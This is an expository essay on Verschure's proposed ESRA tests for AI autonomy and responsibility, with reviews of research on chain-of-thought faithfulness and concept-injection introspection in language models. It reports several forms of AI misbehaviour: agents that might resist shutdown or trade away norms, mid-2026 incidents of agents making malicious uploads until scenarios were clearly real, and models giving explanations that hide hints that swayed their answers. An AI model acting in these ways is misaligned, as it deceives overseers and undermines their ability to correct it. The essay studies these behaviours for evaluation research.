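The weighing robot is also more dangerous, because it will drive through a crowd of children to save seven minutes. Verschure acknowledges that his agents could trade away any norm they had learned, and that an agent with all six capacities might resist being switched off. He therefore proposes separate safety tests for a stop command and for prohibitions that the deployer sets and the agent can't unlearn. These prohibitions would work much like the filter, so they may make a machine safe to deploy without being evidence that it is autonomous.

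### The Evaluation Suite for Responsible Autonomy

The proposed tests form the Evaluation Suite for Responsible Autonomy, or ESRA. An investigator starts from the assumption that the system has neither autonomy nor responsibility and tries to refute it, one capacity at a time:

1. State in advance which internal quantity is supposed to carry the capacity, and how the system should behave if it changes.
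2. Alter that quantity and, as a control, make a sham change that should have no effect.
3. Check that the quantity changes before the behaviour does, and that the behaviour then shifts as predicted.
4. Record the capacity as supported, refuted or not identified.

A system passes only if the tests give evidence of all six capacities, and a high score on one can't make up for a failure on another. A system can also fail by having too much of a capacity. An agent that gives almost no weight to other people is what Verschure calls a psychopath, and one that gives almost all its weight to them is a sycophant.

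"Not identified", which The Brighter Side calls "undetermined", means that the investigator couldn't observe the internal quantity well enough to reach a verdict, so the capacity may be present or absent. This result will be common for commercial AI systems, because outsiders usually can't inspect or modify them and can only vary the situations they encounter, for example by increasing conflict. ESRA allows such indirect tests, but their results are expected to be less certain. The company that built a machine could therefore have enough access to reach a verdict when a regulator doesn't.

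Most of the ESRA experiments remain to be done. Verschure says that no system has yet gone through the full suite and that nobody has built his architecture to its specification. His profiles of a typical human, an AI with externally imposed rules, and patients with various disorders are predictions. The ADA-Collab project is meant to use the same tests to compare an agent that acquires its norms with one that receives them from outside.

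Verschure has applied the test suite from the outside to incidents in mid-2026 in which AI agents behaved harmfully. He judged the agents deficient in drive, self-governance and ownership, left the other capacities undetermined, and took the result to confirm his starting assumption. But under his own rules, failing to refute an assumption doesn't confirm it. Part of his evidence is that malicious uploads fell to zero once the scenario was unmistakably real. He infers that the agents were conforming to an imposed frame rather than governing themselves by a norm. But an agent that cared about not harming real people would also behave better once it knew that the people were real. Deciding between these explanations would require access to the agents' internals, which the investigation lacked.

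### Do stated reasons produce a language model's answers?

Researchers have already carried out simpler interventions on language models. Many models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) calls this text faithful to the extent that its steps match the reasoning the model actually used.

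One kind of experiment alters a model's chain of thought and checks whether the answer changes. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes 2023 research in which Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted errors. The models could still reach the correct answer, so in those cases the answer didn't depend on the chain of thought being complete and correct.

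This doesn't prove that the original text did nothing. Suppose the delivery robot has two records of the fence in the park and checks the second only if the first is missing. Erasing the first record won't change the route, even though the robot had been using it to choose the road. Similarly, a model that normally uses a written step might work out that step again when it is missing. To rule this out, an investigator would have to find and disable any backup too.

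Another kind of experiment adds a known influence to the prompt and checks whether the model's explanation mentions it. For example, a researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B and its explanation doesn't mention the professor, the explanation omits something that affected the answer. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models can rationalise answers this way.

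Newer models trained to reason do better, but how much they disclose seems to depend on the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of such models, cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 worked on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A user who saw only its admissions about harmful hints would greatly overestimate how much it discloses.

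Researchers can also ask a model two questions that can't both be answered yes, such as whether the park route is longer than the road route and whether the road route is longer than the park route. A model that answers yes to both, with a different argument each time, has probably produced at least one argument to fit its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* found unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks without added hints. Models trained to reason were generally more faithful, but not entirely so.

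### Planting a thought

All these experiments work with text. In 2025, Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, introduced a more direct method called concept injection. The experimenter finds a pattern of activity that represents a concept, adds it to the numbers passing between the model's layers, and asks whether the model notices an injected thought and what it is about. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time and almost never reported an injection when there was none.

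The near absence of false alarms matters because a model that was merely prone to claiming strange thoughts would also claim them in the control trials. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the report on Anthropic's experiments, describes a further control with random patterns. These had to be much stronger than the concept patterns before Opus 4.1 detected anything, and it still did so in only 9 of 100 trials. The words it claimed to notice had no discernible order. The model may therefore sometimes detect a disturbance without being able to identify it.

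Follow-up experiments suggest that a model can detect much that it doesn't report when asked. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with about 32 billion weights. The model normally denied that anything had happened, but its intermediate layers carried clear signs of detection, which weakened in the last layers. When the researchers gave the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%.

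They also measured how much information the model's answers gave about which of nine concepts they had injected. The document raised this from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, about a third of the $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits needed to identify the concept perfectly if all nine are equally likely.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites a 2025 replication by Vogel in which the model's leaning towards "yes" or "no" also depended largely on how the prompt framed the question. It cites Rivera and Africa too, who gave models a small amount of extra training in 2026. Their best result was 95.5% accuracy in detecting injections, with no false alarms, and 71.2% in naming concepts that hadn't appeared in the training. Training can evidently make a model's reports about itself more accurate, so a poor report from a model without this training doesn't show that the model lacks the information.

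How the models detect the injection is less clear. Lederman and Mahowald investigated whether a model might instead notice that its input text looks unusual while the injected pattern is active. The model would then be inferring the injection from a side effect, as someone might conclude that he is drunk because the room seems to sway.

Concept injection shows that an internal state can affect a model's report, but not that the reasons in a report produce the model's choices. To test that, an experimenter would have to alter the state that corresponds to a stated reason and check whether the choice and the report both change. If only the report changed, the stated reason would describe the decision without having produced it. If both changed, the report could be accurate even if the written words had no effect on the choice, because the same internal state might cause each separately.

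### Are all six capacities necessary?

Verschure hypothesises that all six capacities are necessary. He arrived at the list by asking what goes wrong in theories of free will that leave something out, and he predicts that removing any one capacity will produce a recognisable failure. For example, an agent without endogenous drive would only carry out other people's purposes, and one without diachronic integrity would abandon its goals at the first distraction.

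Some of the dependence is built into the equations. Verschure measures the breadth of an agent's options as

$$B_0 = \frac{H}{\log N}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the weights the agent gives to its options and $N$ is the number it can hold in mind. An agent that can hold four options scores 1 if it gives them equal weight, 0.5 if it divides its attention equally between two, and 0 if it considers only one. Diachronic integrity measures how far the agent narrows these options down to a single plan, and Verschure sets it to zero if there was only one option to begin with.

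A woman who sees a child fall into a river and jumps in without considering anything else scores 0 for leeway and therefore 0 for integrity. Oddly, this makes her rescue less free by his definition than if she had also considered something trivial, such as her shoes. He could reply that she has the capacities and didn't need to use them. But he defines freedom as a property of individual acts, so her capacities at other times don't make this act any freer.

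Normative self-governance may be necessary for being a responsible member of society without being necessary for free will. A psychopath may plan a fraud over several months, compare alternatives and carry out the best one. Many people would say that he chose freely, and would blame him for that reason. List separates having free will from being a responsible member of society, but Responsible Autonomy combines them by definition.

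Removing capacities one at a time can't settle this dispute. If an engineer deletes the part of a machine that weighs norms and the machine starts to behave like a psychopath, the experiment shows what that part does. Whether the machine has also lost its free will depends on how free will is defined. Verschure answers a related charge of circularity by saying that the six requirements recur throughout the literature on free will, and that ESRA tests whatever mechanism a system's architecture specifies. People who reject his model of the brain can therefore still use the suite, but they would have to accept his list of requirements.

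### Can a test detect ownership?

Experiential ownership sounds like the hardest capacity to test, but Verschure defines it without reference to what anything feels like. The agent compares its plan with what happens in two respects: whether it is getting closer to its goal as intended, with error $\varepsilon_O$, and whether its movements have the effects it predicted, with error $\varepsilon_c$. Its ownership score is

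$$\rho = (1-\kappa)\,q(\varepsilon_O) + \kappa\,q(\varepsilon_c)$$

Here $q$ is 1 while the error $\varepsilon$ is within the agent's usual tolerance $\tau$, and $\tau/\varepsilon$ when the error is larger. The weight $\kappa$ is 1 divided by the number of steps to the goal, so control matters more as the goal gets closer.

Suppose the delivery robot skids on ice but still makes the progress it intended. If its control error is four times the tolerance, $q(\varepsilon_c)$ is 0.25. Four steps from the house, its ownership score is $0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0.25 \approx 0.81$. On the last step, the score is 0.25. An engineer can test this by secretly steering the robot, which should lower the score. A robot that still attributed the movements entirely to itself would fail the test.

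Ownership in this sense is therefore testable, but a programmer could easily add the calculation to a robot vacuum cleaner. The vacuum cleaner would then distinguish its own movements from a push, and nobody would think that it experienced anything. The word "experiential" implies more than the test measures, although Verschure says that he sets aside how ownership feels.

People can also feel full ownership of movements they only partly produced, so a strong sense of ownership doesn't show that an action came from the agent alone. Verschure cites an experiment in which researchers enhanced the movements of stroke patients' impaired arms in line with what the patients intended. The patients attributed the movements fully to themselves and used those arms more, which is useful in rehabilitation.

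### Causal involvement and sourcehood

If altering a mechanism changes a choice in the predicted way, and a sham change doesn't, the mechanism helped cause the choice. This is good evidence that the mechanism is a difference-making cause in List's sense. Sourcehood requires more, since the mechanism might only pass on what someone else put there. For example, if an operator writes a false memory into the dispatching agent's notes, that memory can be a real cause of the agent's next decision, and an intervention on the notes would confirm it.

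Verschure accepts that a manipulated or indoctrinated agent could pass ESRA, because the suite tests an agent's present capacities and not how it acquired them. He proposes a further test of a norm's origin, which would check whether the norm depends on the experiences that formed it and whether the agent can revise the norm when it discovers errors. The test could distinguish between a concern for children that the dispatching agent developed through weeks of reports and a sentence stating the same concern that was pasted into its notes. He leaves the details to later work.

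Derk Pereboom's four-case argument challenges this account. Pereboom starts with someone whose reasoning a manipulator has installed, moves step by step to someone shaped by ordinary deterministic causes, and finds no difference between the cases that matters for responsibility. Verschure replies that the argument treats learners as passive, when their own history and state determine what they learn. He also calls it a paradox that an agent could meet historical conditions on control even though an outsider wrote its values. Yet in the companion article, Verschure says that engineers install and shape the "reasons" of artificial systems every day, and that manipulation is no longer a thought experiment for these systems.

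Mele's Ernie is a harder case for the proposed test than an agent with a pasted note. He formed his values through his own experiences and could revise them, so he should pass, even though Diana planned his crime before she created him. An investigator who altered his brain would learn only which parts of it produced the murder.
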